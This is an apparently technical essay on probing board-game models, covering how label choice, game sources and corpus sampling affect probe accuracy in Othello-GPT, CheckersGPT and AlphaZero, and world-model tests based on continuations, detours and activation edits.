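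To see why changing the labels can matter so much, suppose the network encodes the disc on one tile as a single number, $+1$ for "mine" and $-1$ for "yours".

| Disc on the tile | Number when Black is to move | Number when White is to move |
|---|---|---|
| Black | +1 | −1 |
| White | −1 | +1 |

A linear probe for "black" has to give this number a fixed weight. A positive weight works on Black's turns and fails on White's, and a negative weight does the opposite. Over a whole game the two cases cancel out, so the probe learns almost nothing about the colour. A two-layer probe can combine the number with whose turn it is, which would explain why it succeeded with the old labels.

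The 75.0% accuracy fits this account. If the linear probe classifies every empty tile correctly, those tiles contribute about 47 points. The remaining 28 points must come from the 53% of tiles that hold discs, so the probe gets the colour right for about 53% of those discs.

Here the conclusion about how the network represents the board changed from nonlinear to linear, although the positions came from the same source. The mix of positions still contributed to the original failure of linear probes. If Li and colleagues had fitted and scored their probes only on positions with Black to move, "black" and "mine" would have been the same label, and their linear probes would presumably have worked.

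To assign the new labels, Nanda and colleagues assume that Black moves on odd turns and White on even turns. This rule fails when a player has no legal move and must pass, because the other player then moves twice in a row. Cao and colleagues therefore replay every game to find out whose turn it is.

Even with the old labels, the best linear probe on the same network has an accuracy of 79.6% in the study by Li and colleagues and 75.0% in the one by Nanda and colleagues, who tested on 1,000 held-out games rather than on held-out pairs of activations and tiles. It isn't clear whether the different split, the fitting procedure or something else explains this. But the 4.6-point difference between the studies is larger than the 3.2-point difference between the human-game and random-game networks under linear probes, so the 3.2-point difference is weak evidence that the networks differ.

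Nanda and colleagues list probe accuracies of 34% to 37% for a randomly initialised network, which is worse than always answering "empty". A properly fitted probe should at least match that guess, so these figures may be error rates, or the fitting may have gone wrong. A sound control would be especially useful at the trained network's first layer, where the linear probe for "mine" and "yours" already reaches 90.9%, because some of that accuracy may come from simple facts about who placed which disc.

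The network's use of the board state may depend on the stage of the game. Nanda and colleagues compared the earliest layer at which a probe read all 64 tiles correctly with the earliest layer at which the network had the right set of legal moves. From about move 30, the network sometimes had the legal moves at an earlier layer than the full board, and this became more common towards the end of the game. Late in the game, most tiles are full and the empty ones are increasingly likely to be legal moves, so the network may be able to find legal moves with simpler rules.

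The evidence from edits to the activations is mixed. When Nanda and colleagues changed the encoded board in 1,000 endgames, the network's predictions still followed the edited board, with an average of 0.112 errors per case. Hazineh and colleagues edited one layer at a time and found that the edits worked mostly in the middle layers and early in the game. They suggest that the network may rely on surface statistics in late positions. So a probe could score highly on a set full of endgames even if the network doesn't always need the encoded board to predict moves in them.

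Both studies examined networks trained on random games, so they do not show how much of the remaining error in the human-game network would disappear with a better choice of labels.

### What changes between the two networks

The random training set is about 178 times as large as the human one, and this difference could easily matter more than how the moves were chosen. In Balogh and Jelasity's chess networks, piece accuracy rose steeply with the number of random games, and the network trained on human games was more accurate when both kinds had 500,000 games. Those results are for chess, and each network was probed on its own positions, but they are a good reason not to attribute the low 1.7% error to the randomness of the games.

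The two sets also call for different predictions. In random games, every legal move is about equally likely after a given sequence, so the best prediction is the full set of legal moves. Championship games mostly contain moves that a strong player would consider, so the best prediction leaves out many legal moves. Predicting human games therefore depends less on determining exactly which moves are legal. Li and colleagues found some evidence of this difference when they edited single tiles in the encoded board. In the random-game network, the tiles that mattered were mainly those that made the predicted move legal, while in the human-game network many other tiles mattered too.

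Li and colleagues do not state which games they used to fit and score each network's probes. Presumably they probed each network on its own kind of game. If so, the positions used for fitting and scoring changed along with the network. If instead they used one set of games for both networks, those games were unfamiliar to one network but not the other. Neither arrangement isolates the effect of the probing positions.

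Repeated openings might also inflate probe accuracy on human games. Li and colleagues split individual pairs rather than whole games, so two games with the same opening can put identical activations on both sides of the split. Championship players repeat popular openings far more often than random players do, so a flexible probe could memorize more of the answers. This would make the human-game network look better than it should, and the true gap between the two networks would be larger than the measured one. Chawla and colleagues reduced the overlap between the network's training data and the probes' data by sampling 100,000 new games for the probes.

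Other properties of the games could have the opposite effect. Li and colleagues sorted their scoring data by how long each tile had been in its current state. The two-layer probes were less accurate on tiles that had just changed, or had not changed for a long time, than on tiles in between. If discs change colour at different rates in human and random games, the probe scores will differ even if the network handles any given pattern of flips equally well in both.

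A crossed test could separate these explanations. For each network, a researcher would fit one probe on human games and another on random games, then score both probes on held-out games of each kind. This would give eight error rates across the two networks. The published two-layer results appear to provide two of them.

| Probe | Human-game network | Random-game network |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted and scored on human games | 9.4% | ? |
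| Fitted on human games, scored on random games | ? | ? |
| Fitted on random games, scored on human games | ? | ? |
| Fitted and scored on random games | ? | 1.7% |

The top right cell would be the most informative. If the random-game network had an error of about 2% on human games, then human positions would not be especially hard to read, and the 9.4% would have to come from the other network or its training. If its error rose to about 8%, the positions would account for most of the gap. The middle rows would show whether a probe fitted to one source works on the other without refitting. Controlling for training set size would also require a third network, trained on only 112,000 random games. All of these probes should use the labels "mine" and "yours", because otherwise a linear probe will fail regardless of the source of the games.

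No published study seems to fill in the missing cells. The closest is probably *mOthello* (2024), which fits a probe on games written in one "language" of move tokens and uses it to reconstruct the board from games in another, to measure how well a network aligns its representations across languages. The same method would work for human and random games, though these differ in how players choose moves rather than in how the moves are named.

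### A partial replication in checkers

In *CheckersGPT*, Joshi, Sharma and Modi (2024) repeated the comparison with checkers. They trained move-sequence models on 22,607 human games and on 16 million random ones. Like Chess-GPT, these models read and predict one character at a time. Linear probes classify each of the 32 playable squares as "mine", "yours" or "empty", and half of the probing data is the test set.

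For the eight-layer networks, the best probe scored 86.6% with human games and 87.2% with random games. The best score for an untrained control was 75.7%. So the gap between trained and untrained networks also appears in checkers, but not the large gap between human and random games. The ranking varies by layer, with the random-game network ahead by almost five points at layer 5 and the human-game network ahead by about one point at layer 8.

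Joshi and colleagues had each network generate 100 games and counted the legal moves before the first mistake in each game. The human-game network made 4,808 in total, while the random-game network made only around 100, or about one per game. In Othello, by contrast, the random-game network almost never made an illegal move.

The probe scores 87.2% even though the network can hardly play one legal move. The two measurements use different positions. The probe reads activations from real games, in which every earlier move is legal. When the network generates a game, it must spell each move correctly, one character at a time, and a single wrong character ends the count. The network could therefore track the board fairly well and still fail the generation test.

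The human-game network's near-perfect legality may come from memorising many of its training games rather than from a good grasp of the rules. Joshi and colleagues trained for 600,000 steps with 100 sequences per step. If each sequence is one game, the network went through its human games about 2,700 times, compared with about four times for the random games. A game reproduced from memory would be legal throughout. Checking how many of the 100 generated games appear in the training set would settle this.

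The same problem may affect its probes. Joshi and colleagues kept only 1% of the human games, about 226, out of training. Unless they fitted the probes on very few games, most probing positions probably came from games the network had seen thousands of times.

The checkers study clipped its random games to between 100 and 400 characters to bring their lengths closer to those of the human games. This reduces the risk that one set contains many more late positions than the other. But like the Othello study, it doesn't report results for a probe fitted on one source and scored on the other.

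### Two meanings of random play

"Random games" can refer to more than one set of positions. A program might draw each move with equal probability from the legal ones, or draw a whole game with equal probability from all possible finished games. These methods agree only if, at every position, each legal move leads to the same number of finished games.

In a small example game, the first player chooses A or B. The game can end in only one way after A and in three ways after B. The table shows how often each finished game occurs.

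| Finished game | Drawing each move uniformly | Drawing finished games uniformly |
|---|---|---|
| A, then its only reply | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| B, then reply 1 | 1/6 | 1/4 |
| B, then reply 2 | 1/6 | 1/4 |
| B, then reply 3 | 1/6 | 1/4 |

In general, if there are $b_i$ legal moves at turn $i$ of a game with $T$ moves, the first method produces that game with probability

$$P(\text{game}) = \prod_{i=1}^{T} \frac{1}{b_i}$$

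The second method gives each of the $N$ finished games probability $1/N$, so it favours moves that keep many options open later. The first method favours games in which the players had few options.

The way a program draws random games changes a probe's score, even when all the positions are legal and free of strategy. Suppose a probe on the tiny game is always right after A and right 80% of the time after B. It scores 90% if the program draws moves uniformly, and 85% if it draws finished games uniformly.

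Li and colleagues very probably generated their random games by choosing each move uniformly from the legal ones, though their wording could also mean that they drew uniformly from all finished games. Drawing that way would require counting the finished games that could follow each legal move, which is extremely hard in a game this large. Nanda and colleagues, who worked with the same network, describe its training moves as uniformly chosen from the valid ones. Joshi and colleagues explicitly say they drew one move at a time in checkers.

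Othello's four opening moves are C5, D6, E3 and F4. Rotating or reflecting the board turns any of them into any other, so each leads to the same number of finished games, and both methods choose each one 25% of the time. The methods can differ only from White's first reply onward, so the opening move doesn't show which one was used.

Cao and colleagues tested whether the moves in a later public corpus of 990,623 random games were chosen uniformly from the legal ones. They grouped the games by their first five moves and compared the next move in each group with a uniform choice. No group with at least 400 games differed clearly from uniform. So the moves in this corpus look random when examined one at a time, at least near the start of the game.

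But the check also showed that one of the four openings accounts for only 10.78% of the games instead of 25%. Someone had sorted the corpus by the games' moves and then cut it off at 45 megabytes, which removed part of the last opening. If the other three openings are complete, each has about 295,000 games and the last has about 107,000, so roughly 64% of its games are missing. Because of the sorting, the surviving games are not a random sample. White has three possible replies to the first move, and most of the surviving games in this opening probably have the same one.

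Every game left in the corpus is legal, and a probe's average accuracy may hardly change. The risk is greater for results about individual tiles. Cao and colleagues warn that such a result can reflect an asymmetry in the corpus rather than in the network. For example, a researcher might find that a probe is more accurate on one side of the board and wrongly attribute this to how the network represents the board.

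The corpus also differs from unrestricted random play in that every game has exactly 60 moves. An Othello game can end earlier if neither player has a legal move, so whoever built the corpus apparently left out the shorter games. A test of the early moves would be unlikely to detect this selection.

Cao and colleagues found that their loading procedure reads only the first $N + 10{,}000$ rows of the corpus when asked for $N$ games. Repeating an experiment with a new random seed is therefore a weaker check than it seems, because the new games come from the same small part of the corpus. When two of their experiments need separate games, Cao and colleagues remove exact duplicates.

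### Training without one opening

Li and colleagues had earlier removed an opening on purpose to test whether Othello-GPT was simply memorising games. They cut off a quarter of the game tree by training a network on 20 million random games, none of which began with C5. The network's most probable move was illegal only 0.02% of the time, compared with 0.01% for the network trained on all four openings.

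The result is good evidence that the network did not memorise whole sequences, because a game that opens with C5 differs from every training game at the first move. It also suggests that the shortage of one opening in the later corpus would do little harm to the legal play of a network trained on that corpus.

Excluding games that begin with C5 from training is a fairly mild test of unfamiliar positions. Each of those games has a mirror image that begins with a permitted opening, so the training games contain all the same patterns of discs on other tiles. C5 still appears in them as a later move. Li and colleagues point out that different sequences can lead to the same board, so some of the test boards may have appeared in training. The moves after the opening were also random in both training and testing.

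The experiment tested whether the network's moves were legal, and Li and colleagues report no probe for this network. We therefore don't know whether a probe fitted on games with the three permitted openings would still recover the board state after C5 or need refitting.

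## Othello-GPT after unusual moves and on boards no game can reach

Othello-GPT plays legally after an opening missing from its training games, but every later move in that test was of the kind it was trained on. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) gave the same two published networks harder tests. They checked whether each network treats a board the same way regardless of which moves led to it, and whether it keeps playing legally after a program has replaced some of its moves. The network trained on random games did almost perfectly, while the one trained on human games did very badly, even though probes can recover much of the board from its activations.

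These tests use only the probabilities that a network gives to moves, so they don't need a probe.

### Why one next move is not enough

A common way to test a move-sequence model is to check whether its most probable next move is legal. Vafa and colleagues use an invented game to show that this test can mislead. Players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000, until the board is full. A model that picks a column at random uses no information about the board, but its move is legal in more than 99% of states because a column is rarely full.

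The same thing happens on a small scale in Othello. After Black opens on C5, White can reply on C4, C6 or E6. After Black opens on D6, the board is different but White has the same three replies. To tell the boards apart by their legal moves, we have to look two moves ahead. If White plays C6, Black can play D6 or C7 on the first board, but neither move is legal on the second.

The Myhill-Nerode theorem, from formal language theory, generalizes this. If two states of a game differ in what can follow, some sequence of moves is legal from one and illegal from the other, though it may be long. Vafa and colleagues therefore compare whole continuations, counting one as accepted if the network gives every move in it a probability above 1%.

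### Compression and distinction

Compression is a test of whether a network accepts the same continuations after two move lists that lead to the same board.

| Turn | First order | Second order | Colour of D5 afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | C5 | D6 | Black |
| White | C6 | C6 | White |
| Black | D6 | C5 | Black |

Both orders end with black discs on C5, D4, D5, D6 and E5, and white discs on C6 and E4. White now has two legal moves, C4 and E6. A network that has learned the rules should treat only these two as legal after either order, and its predictions for the two games should continue to match if the same moves follow. A network fails this test if, for example, it gives C4 a probability of 30% after the first order and 0.5% after the second.

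To find pairs of move lists that lead to the same board, Vafa and colleagues simulated 1,000 random games and picked boards that occurred in at least two of them. They sampled 30 complete continuations from the network after one move list, using only moves above the threshold, and checked whether those moves were also above the threshold after the other list. If even one was not, the pair scored 0. Sampling more continuations could only reveal more disagreements, so the published score is an upper bound.

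Distinction asks whether the network can tell different boards apart. Let $b_1$ and $b_2$ be two boards after equally many moves, and $s_1$ and $s_2$ the move lists that led to them. $L(b)$ is the set of continuations that are legal from board $b$, and $M(s)$ the set that the network accepts after list $s$. $T$ contains the shortest continuations that are legal from $b_1$ but not from $b_2$, such as "C6, D6" in the example above. $P$ contains the shortest ones that the network accepts after $s_1$ but not after $s_2$. The two scores are

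$$\text{recall} = \frac{|T \cap (M(s_1)\setminus M(s_2))|}{|T|}, \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{|P \cap (L(b_1)\setminus L(b_2))|}{|P|}$$

where the backslash means "but not in". Recall is the share of real differences that the network picks up, and precision is the share of the differences it makes that are real. Since there are far too many continuations to list, Vafa and colleagues estimate both scores from samples.

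| Network | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained control | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.14 |
| Human-game network | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 |
| Random-game network | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The network trained on human games does no better on compression than a network with random weights. Vafa and colleagues conclude that it has not recovered the rules of Othello, but that the network trained on random games has.

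### How much the threshold matters

The conclusion about the random-game network seems safe. That network has learned to spread its probability evenly over the legal moves, so with ten legal moves each gets about 10%, and illegal moves get almost nothing. A threshold of 1% therefore separates legal moves from illegal ones.

The threshold is much harder to justify for the human-game network, because a good predictor of strong players' games should give many legal moves a low probability. If a poor but legal move gets 1.1% after one order of moves and 0.9% after the other, the test counts a disagreement, even though the two predictions are practically the same.

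The scoring rule then magnifies such disagreements. Thirty continuations of about 50 moves give roughly 1,500 chances to disagree. A network that disagreed with itself at random on one move in 200 would pass fewer than one pair in 1,000, and its score would round to 0.00. So the human-game network's zero is compatible with anything from a slight inconsistency to complete confusion. (By the same arithmetic, the random-game network's 0.98 corresponds to about one disagreement in 75,000 moves, which is remarkable.)

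Recall has a similar problem, because Vafa and colleagues sample the true continuations from random legal play. Suppose the human-game network represented both boards perfectly but gave only half of all legal moves more than 1% probability. It would accept a random two-move continuation about a quarter of the time, which would limit its recall on such continuations to about 0.25, close to the measured recall of 0.27.

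Even a perfect predictor of human games might fail the compression test, because the order of moves can reveal something about the players, and players differ in what they like to do next. Rose's *Intro to openings*, a guide for new players, reports that most experts always make their first move in the same place, because this makes familiar positions easier to recognise. An expert who always opens on C5 can reach the example board only by the first order. One of the two orders may therefore be rare in the championship games, depending on which opening most players prefer.

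The test is also harder for the human-game network because all the boards come from random games, with openings that human players would seldom choose. Pairs of move lists from championship games would better measure its consistency on the kind of games it was trained on.

Vafa and colleagues varied the threshold only for networks they trained on taxi routes through Manhattan. A network trained on random walks through the streets scored 0.46 on compression with a threshold of 1% and 0.79 with a threshold of 0.01%, while its distinction scores hardly changed. At 0.0001%, its compression rose to 0.99, but its distinction recall fell to 0.11 because it accepted almost anything. The same sweep on the Othello network trained on human games would show how much the threshold contributes to its score of zero.

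### Replacing some of the network's moves

The detour test avoids most of these problems. The network plays out a game, and at each turn a program may replace the network's move with another legal one. A random detour uses any legal move, and an adversarial detour uses the legal move that the network ranks lowest. Vafa and colleagues then count the games that stay legal throughout. The network can rank any number of legal moves low without failing this test, as long as the moves it picks are legal.

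| Network | Kind of detour | 0% replaced | 1% | 10% | 25% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-game | Random | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Human-game | Adversarial | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Random-game | Random | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Random-game | Adversarial | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.97 |

The 1% column overstates how well the human-game network handles detours, because the program replaces no moves in about 55% of 60-move games ($0.99^{60}$). Those games should all be legal, as they are in the first column. The overall share of 66% therefore implies that only about a quarter of the games with at least one random detour stayed legal. For adversarial detours the figure is about a third, but the published shares have standard errors of 0.05, so the two kinds of detour don't clearly differ.

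When the network chooses every move itself, without detours, it gets a perfect score, but it also follows lines to which it assigns high probability, presumably the ones most common in its training data. If it always plays its top move, it may even repeat the same game every time. On championship games outside its training set, 5.17% of its top moves are illegal, or about three per game. So a human game can already take the network away from lines common in its training data, and a single random move often takes it further.

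Random detours hardly test the random-game network on unfamiliar positions, because it learned from games in which every move was random. Adversarial detours add little, since the network gives all legal moves about the same probability and its lowest-ranked legal move is nearly arbitrary. Testing it on comparably unfamiliar positions would require long runs of strong moves, such as those in championship games.

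The detours also don't show whether the human-game network fails because its training games were strategic or because it had so few of them. The taxi networks offer some evidence on this. Vafa and colleagues trained one on 2.9 million shortest paths and a larger one on 31 million paths that were shortest under simulated traffic. The second network was no better at compression, and with 10% random detours both produced a valid route less than one time in ten. With the same detours, the network trained on 91 million random walks always produced a valid route. This suggests that the variety of the training sequences matters more than their number, at least for street maps. Nobody seems to have made the same comparison for Othello.

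The taxi networks also show that a probe score may predict little about such failures. A linear probe identified the current intersection with 91% accuracy in the shortest-path network and 92% in the traffic one, compared with 10% in an untrained control. By that measure, both networks encode their location. But the probe's accuracy is an average over routes like those in training, and detours produce routes unlike them.

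Vafa and colleagues write that the older measures show the two Othello networks performing similarly. This seems too strong, since Li and colleagues had already found that the human-game network had many more illegal top moves and a much higher probe error than the other. The detours also show how steeply performance falls once play leaves the familiar lines. It would be hard to predict from a 5% error rate on human games that 95% of games will go wrong when a program replaces one move in ten.

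It is still unclear what fails inside the network after a detour. To play legally, a move-sequence model has to do something equivalent to working out the board from the moves and then the legal moves from the board. Either step could fail. If a probe refitted on detour games still read the board well, the failure would more likely be in the second step.

### Boards that no game can reach

Li and colleagues' editing experiments test only the second step, because the edit supplies the new board and the network doesn't have to compute it from the moves.

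Each test case consists of a partial game, a tile and a new state for that tile. The network reads the game, and the researchers adjust its activations $x$ at the last move by small steps

$$x' = x - \alpha\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(p(x), B')}{\partial x}$$

where $p(x)$ is the probe's output, $B'$ the board they want, $\mathcal{L}$ the mismatch between the two, and $\alpha$ the size of a step. These are the same calculations that train a probe, except that the probe stays fixed and the activations change. One edit isn't enough, because later layers also draw on activations from earlier moves, which still describe the old board. In one example, the network had restored the original disc by the next layer. Li and colleagues therefore repeat the edit at every layer from the fourth to the eighth. Starting earlier disturbs layers that don't yet encode the board reliably, and starting much later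 leaves the network too few layers to work out new moves.

The test set has 1,000 cases in which a legal game can reach the edited board and 1,000 in which no game can. Every first move flips exactly one disc, so after Black opens on C5 there are four black discs and one white. Turning D5 back to white makes the board unreachable, because it leaves three black discs and two white, which can't happen after one move. We can still apply the rules to this board, and White's legal moves change from C4, C6 and E6 to B5, C4, D3, E6 and F5.

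If the edited board has $N$ legal moves, Li and colleagues take the network's $N$ most probable moves and count the illegal moves included and the legal moves left out.

| Edited boards | Average errors after the edit | Average errors without the edit |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 reachable | 0.12 | 2.68 |
| 1,000 unreachable | 0.06 | 2.59 |

The last column compares the network's original predictions with the legal moves on the edited board. Because the network always gets exactly $N$ predictions, each illegal move takes the place of a legal one and counts as two errors. An average of 0.12 therefore means that at most 6% of the reachable boards had any mistake, and 0.06 means at most 3% of the unreachable ones did.

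There were fewer errors on the unfamiliar boards, but I wouldn't read much into the gap because the two sets may differ in other ways, such as how late in the game the positions come.

 

A likely reason is that the legality of a move, such as White playing B5, depends on the discs in a few straight lines through that square, not on whether the whole board could arise in a game. A white disc between two black ones is a common pattern in random games, even if it never occurs after a single move, so an unreachable board can consist entirely of familiar patterns. The human-game network, by contrast, fails after detours on boards that are all reachable. How unfamiliar a position is to a network evidently depends much more on its training data than on whether a legal game could produce the position.

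This is still a mild test, because every case starts from an ordinary legal game and the edit changes the network's encoding of only one tile. On average, this alters the set of legal moves by only 2.12 tiles. The test also used the random-game network, which had seen an enormous range of boards. Changing ten or twenty discs at once, or testing the human-game network, would take the network much further from its training games. The stage of the game may also matter, as it did in the editing experiments of Hazineh and colleagues.

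### Illegal moves in the input

Detours use only legal moves, and Li and colleagues edited the board after a legal game. Cao and colleagues instead gave the random-game network move lists that contain an illegal move, which never occurred in its training data.

They took 800 random games and, at many points in each, swapped the real move for an illegal one, keeping all earlier moves the same. They then fitted a linear probe to the layer 5 activations at that move, splitting the data by game. On held-out games, the probe distinguished legal from illegal moves with an AUC of 0.94 and an accuracy of 89%, against 50% for guessing. A second probe, which also had to classify the type of violation, was right 78% of the time, against 25% for guessing.

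As a check, Cao and colleagues compared pairs of legal moves from the same position. The probe could not tell them apart (AUC 0.49), so it was not simply detecting that a move had been replaced. But they report no control with an untrained network, and a probe might detect some moves onto occupied tiles even in a network with random weights.

The probe may also detect something simpler than legality. Every legal move in Othello flips at least one disc, so if the network updates its encoded board after each move, its activations should look different when nothing flips. The high AUC would then be a by-product of ordinary board tracking. That would still be interesting, because it would mean the tracking responds distinctively to moves that never occur in training.

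After an illegal move, there is no right answer to score a board probe against, because the rules don't define what the board looks like. A researcher could treat the illegal move as a pass, or place the disc without flipping anything, but the score would depend on that choice. Cao and colleagues instead let the network continue the game and measured how far its activations drifted from those of the original game. More than eight moves later, the drift after an illegal move was within 0.5% of the drift after a different legal move. The illegal move no longer stood out by then, but games that branch drift apart anyway, which could hide a smaller lasting effect.

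Cao and colleagues also measured how often the network makes illegal moves itself. They had it generate 1,000 games by drawing each move from its own probabilities, and report that the probability of an illegal move reaches 7.1% at move 58. The caption of their graph describes this as the probability for the next move, but their appendix defines it as cumulative. If $p_t$ is the probability that the network gives to all illegal moves at turn $t$, the curve shows

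$$1-\prod_{t'\le t}(1-p_{t'})$$

averaged over the games that are still legal at that point. On this definition, 7.1% is the chance of at least one illegal move somewhere in the game so far, which works out at about 0.13% per move. The share of games that actually contained an illegal move was higher, at 11.5%, partly because games drop out of the average once they go wrong.

The rise towards the end of the game is therefore weak evidence that late positions are harder. A network with a constant risk of 0.13% per move would reach a cumulative risk of 3.6% by move 29 and 7.1% by move 58. There are independent reasons to suspect that late positions are harder, including signs that the network relies on simpler rules there, but testing this requires measuring the risk at each move separately.

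When the random-game network draws its moves at random from its own nearly uniform probabilities, the resulting games closely resemble its training games, yet it breaks the rules in 11.5% of them. Its single most probable move, by contrast, is illegal only 0.01% of the time. The network is therefore not sound when it samples its moves, even without unusual positions.

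## AlphaZero probed on human games, its own games and constructed Hex boards

AlphaZero never saw a human game while learning chess, but McGrath and colleagues fitted and scored all their probes on positions from human games. The Othello tests used unfamiliar games mostly to find where a network fails, whereas McGrath and colleagues used unfamiliar positions to follow what a network learns. They had good reasons for this choice, but it also limited what their probes could find.

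### From 100,000 games to a set of positions

McGrath and colleagues drew 100,000 games at random from ChessBase, a large archive of human games, and computed the activations and the value of each concept for every position. They removed duplicates, then randomly sampled the fitting and scoring positions, along with another 30,000 for validation.

Removing duplicates eliminates most opening positions, because every game starts from the same position and only 20 positions are possible after White's first move. If games last about 72 moves (counting each player's move separately) and the first ten positions of a typical game also occur in other games, this cuts about 14% of the positions, nearly all of them from openings. A probe therefore can't score well just by memorising popular openings, which was a possible problem with the human games in Li and colleagues' study of Othello.

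Because the researchers sampled positions rather than whole games, positions from one game can still end up in both the fitting and scoring sets. But if ChessBase games are about as long as the human games that Balogh and Jelasity used, only about one in 70 positions in the archive sample (100,000 of about 7 million) was used for fitting. The chance that the position just before or just after a given scoring position was used for fitting is then about 3%, compared with 96% when Li and colleagues used a random 80% of their data for fitting.

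Rare yes-or-no concepts have less of this protection. McGrath and colleagues used equal numbers of positive and negative examples for these concepts, so the rarest had smaller sets. The smallest set had 50,363 positions for fitting, about 25,000 of them positive. If the researchers split the positives in the same proportions as their other data, they had about 40,000 positives in total, or roughly 0.6% of all positions. They would then have used almost every positive example, and two positions from the same game with the same pinned pawn could easily land on opposite sides of the split.

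### Sparse probes and their controls

The concepts include parts of the evaluation function of Stockfish 8, an older version of the chess engine, and 116 that the researchers programmed themselves. For a numerical concept $c$ and the activations $z_d$ at layer $d$, the probe $g_w$ is a weighted sum of the activations plus a constant. Fitting it means finding the weights that minimise

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\big(g_w(z_d(x_n))-c(x_n)\big)^2+\lambda\sum_i |w_i|$$

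The first part is the average squared error over the fitting positions. The second part is a penalty of $\lambda$ for each unit of weight. If an activation would reduce the error by less than the penalty it adds, its weight becomes exactly zero, which is why the probe is called sparse. The researchers chose $\lambda$ by cross-validation, trying several values and keeping the one that worked best on data left out of the fit. For yes-or-no concepts, they passed the weighted sum through a logistic function, which turns it into a probability.

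They fitted a new probe for every concept, layer and checkpoint (a saved version of the network) across a million training steps. They also used three controls. The first was a probe fitted on the raw input, which shows how much of a concept a weighted sum can recover without the network. The others were an untrained control and a probe fitted on random labels, which scored zero everywhere.

For many concepts the scores were low in the raw input and the untrained network, and often stayed low until about 32,000 training steps. Later in training, they rose quickly through the early layers and levelled off, typically by layer 10. A rise in $r^2$ from one layer to a later one means that the network has put information about the position into a form that a weighted sum can use better. The later layer can't add information about the position, since the network computes every layer from the input.

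This is good evidence that training made human concepts easier to read. But all three controls use the same human positions, so they don't measure how the scores would change with positions from other sources.

### Why keep the positions fixed

AlphaZero trains on the most recent million positions from its self-play games, and a newer network takes over playing those games every 1,000 training steps. Scoring probes on each checkpoint's own recent games could therefore be misleading. The score is $r^2 = 1 - E/V$, where $E$ is the probe's mean squared error and $V$ is the variance of the concept over the scoring positions, so a change in $V$ between checkpoints would change the score even if $E$ stayed the same.

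Suppose the concept is White's lead in material, counted in pawns. An early checkpoint plays almost at random and constantly loses pieces, so the lead varies a lot in its games. A late checkpoint rarely loses material for nothing, so the lead stays close to zero. The table uses invented numbers and assumes that each probe makes errors of the same size on human games and on the checkpoint's own games. "Spread" is the standard deviation of the lead, which is 2 pawns in the human games.

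| Checkpoint | Typical error of the probe | $r^2$ on human games | Spread in the checkpoint's own games | $r^2$ on its own games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 2.0 pawns | 0.00 | 5 pawns | 0.84 |
| Late | 0.8 pawns | 0.84 | 1 pawn | 0.36 |

The late checkpoint's probe is much more accurate, and the score on human games reflects this. On the checkpoints' own games, the score falls from 0.84 to 0.36, making it look as though AlphaZero is forgetting how to count pieces. When the positions are fixed, $V$ can't change, so any change in $r^2$ must come from the probe's errors.

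This is a strong argument for using the same positions at every checkpoint, but they need not come from human games. A researcher could instead take 100,000 positions from the final network's games. Still, human games don't favour any particular checkpoint, and they contain many of the situations for which people invented the concepts. They also suit a study that also compares AlphaZero's development with the history of human chess.

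That last advantage has a drawback. Human players create those situations on purpose, so concepts that are separate under the rules tend to appear together in their games. In the Nimzo-Indian Defence, for example, Black often trades a bishop for a knight to give White doubled pawns (two pawns on the same file), while White keeps both bishops. If many of the human games follow this pattern, a probe for doubled pawns may partly detect the two bishops. The link could be weaker or stronger in AlphaZero's games, depending on how often it plays such lines.

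The distribution shift between a fixed set of human positions and the network's training games also changes from checkpoint to checkpoint. McGrath and colleagues found that AlphaZero starts out with different openings from those in human history and plays a greater variety of moves, so its recent training games may become more or less similar to the human set as it improves.

The choice of positions matters most when a probe's accuracy falls during training. After about 100,000 training steps, Stockfish's material score became harder to predict from AlphaZero's later layers. Stockfish's score for threats became easier to predict as AlphaZero got stronger, and then harder. The network may have replaced these human formulas with better judgements of its own. Alternatively, its later layers may have become specialised for positions from its own games and less orderly on positions from human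 games. Probing all the checkpoints on a second fixed set of positions, taken from AlphaZero's games, would help to decide between these explanations. If accuracy fell there too, unfamiliar positions would be an unlikely cause.

### Rare concepts in balanced sets

Balancing the positions for each yes-or-no concept solves the problem of base rates, because a constant guess is then right exactly half the time. McGrath and colleagues rescale the accuracy $a$ to $2a-1$, so chance scores 0 and perfect accuracy scores 1. Balancing lets them compare common concepts with rare ones, but the scores no longer reflect how rare a concept is.

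A probe that is right on 95% of positive positions and 95% of negative ones would score 0.90 on a balanced set. In 100,000 ordinary positions, of which 600 are positive, it would find 570 of the positives but wrongly flag 4,970 of the other 99,400. About nine in ten of the positions it flagged would not have the property. The balanced score shows that the activations carry information about the concept, but not that the probe can reliably pick out examples from a real game.

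The choice of negative examples matters as well. One of the concepts is whether the opponent is threatening checkmate in one move. Suppose such threats arise only when a king is exposed, and that 10% of the positions without a threat also have an exposed king. A probe that detects only exposed kings would be right on every positive position and on 90% of the negatives, for an accuracy of 95% and a score of 0.90. If all the negatives had exposed kings too, it would score 0. (These figures are invented, and real threats are less tidy.)

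The controls might not catch this, because a trained network could well represent exposed kings much more clearly than the raw input or an untrained network does. The score would then rise during training even if the network never represented the threat itself. A researcher could test for this by choosing negatives that resemble the positives in everything except the threat, but the set would then look even less like ordinary chess.

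### The positions with the largest errors

McGrath and colleagues also examined the worst errors of the probe that best predicted Stockfish's total score for a position, at layer 10 of the fully trained network. They took the largest 0.05% of its errors, or about 15 of the 30,000 scoring positions. In 12 of these, the probe rated White's position higher than Stockfish did, and in all 12, Black's queen could be taken.

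The target in this case comes from Stockfish's evaluation function, which scores the board without playing out the next moves, so it gives Black credit for a queen that may be about to be captured. McGrath and colleagues discuss these positions as possible signs of look-ahead, in which AlphaZero's activations already reflect the capture. If so, the probe is scored as wrong because the network's assessment is better than the label.

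Strong human players seldom leave a queen hanging by accident, so many positions with a hanging queen probably come from the middle of an exchange. If Black's queen has just taken White's and White is about to take back, counting pieces puts White about nine pawns behind, although material will be level one move later. Keeping only quiet positions would have removed these cases and given a higher $r^2$ for the same network. Using positions from random games would probably lower it, because random players often leave queens hanging.

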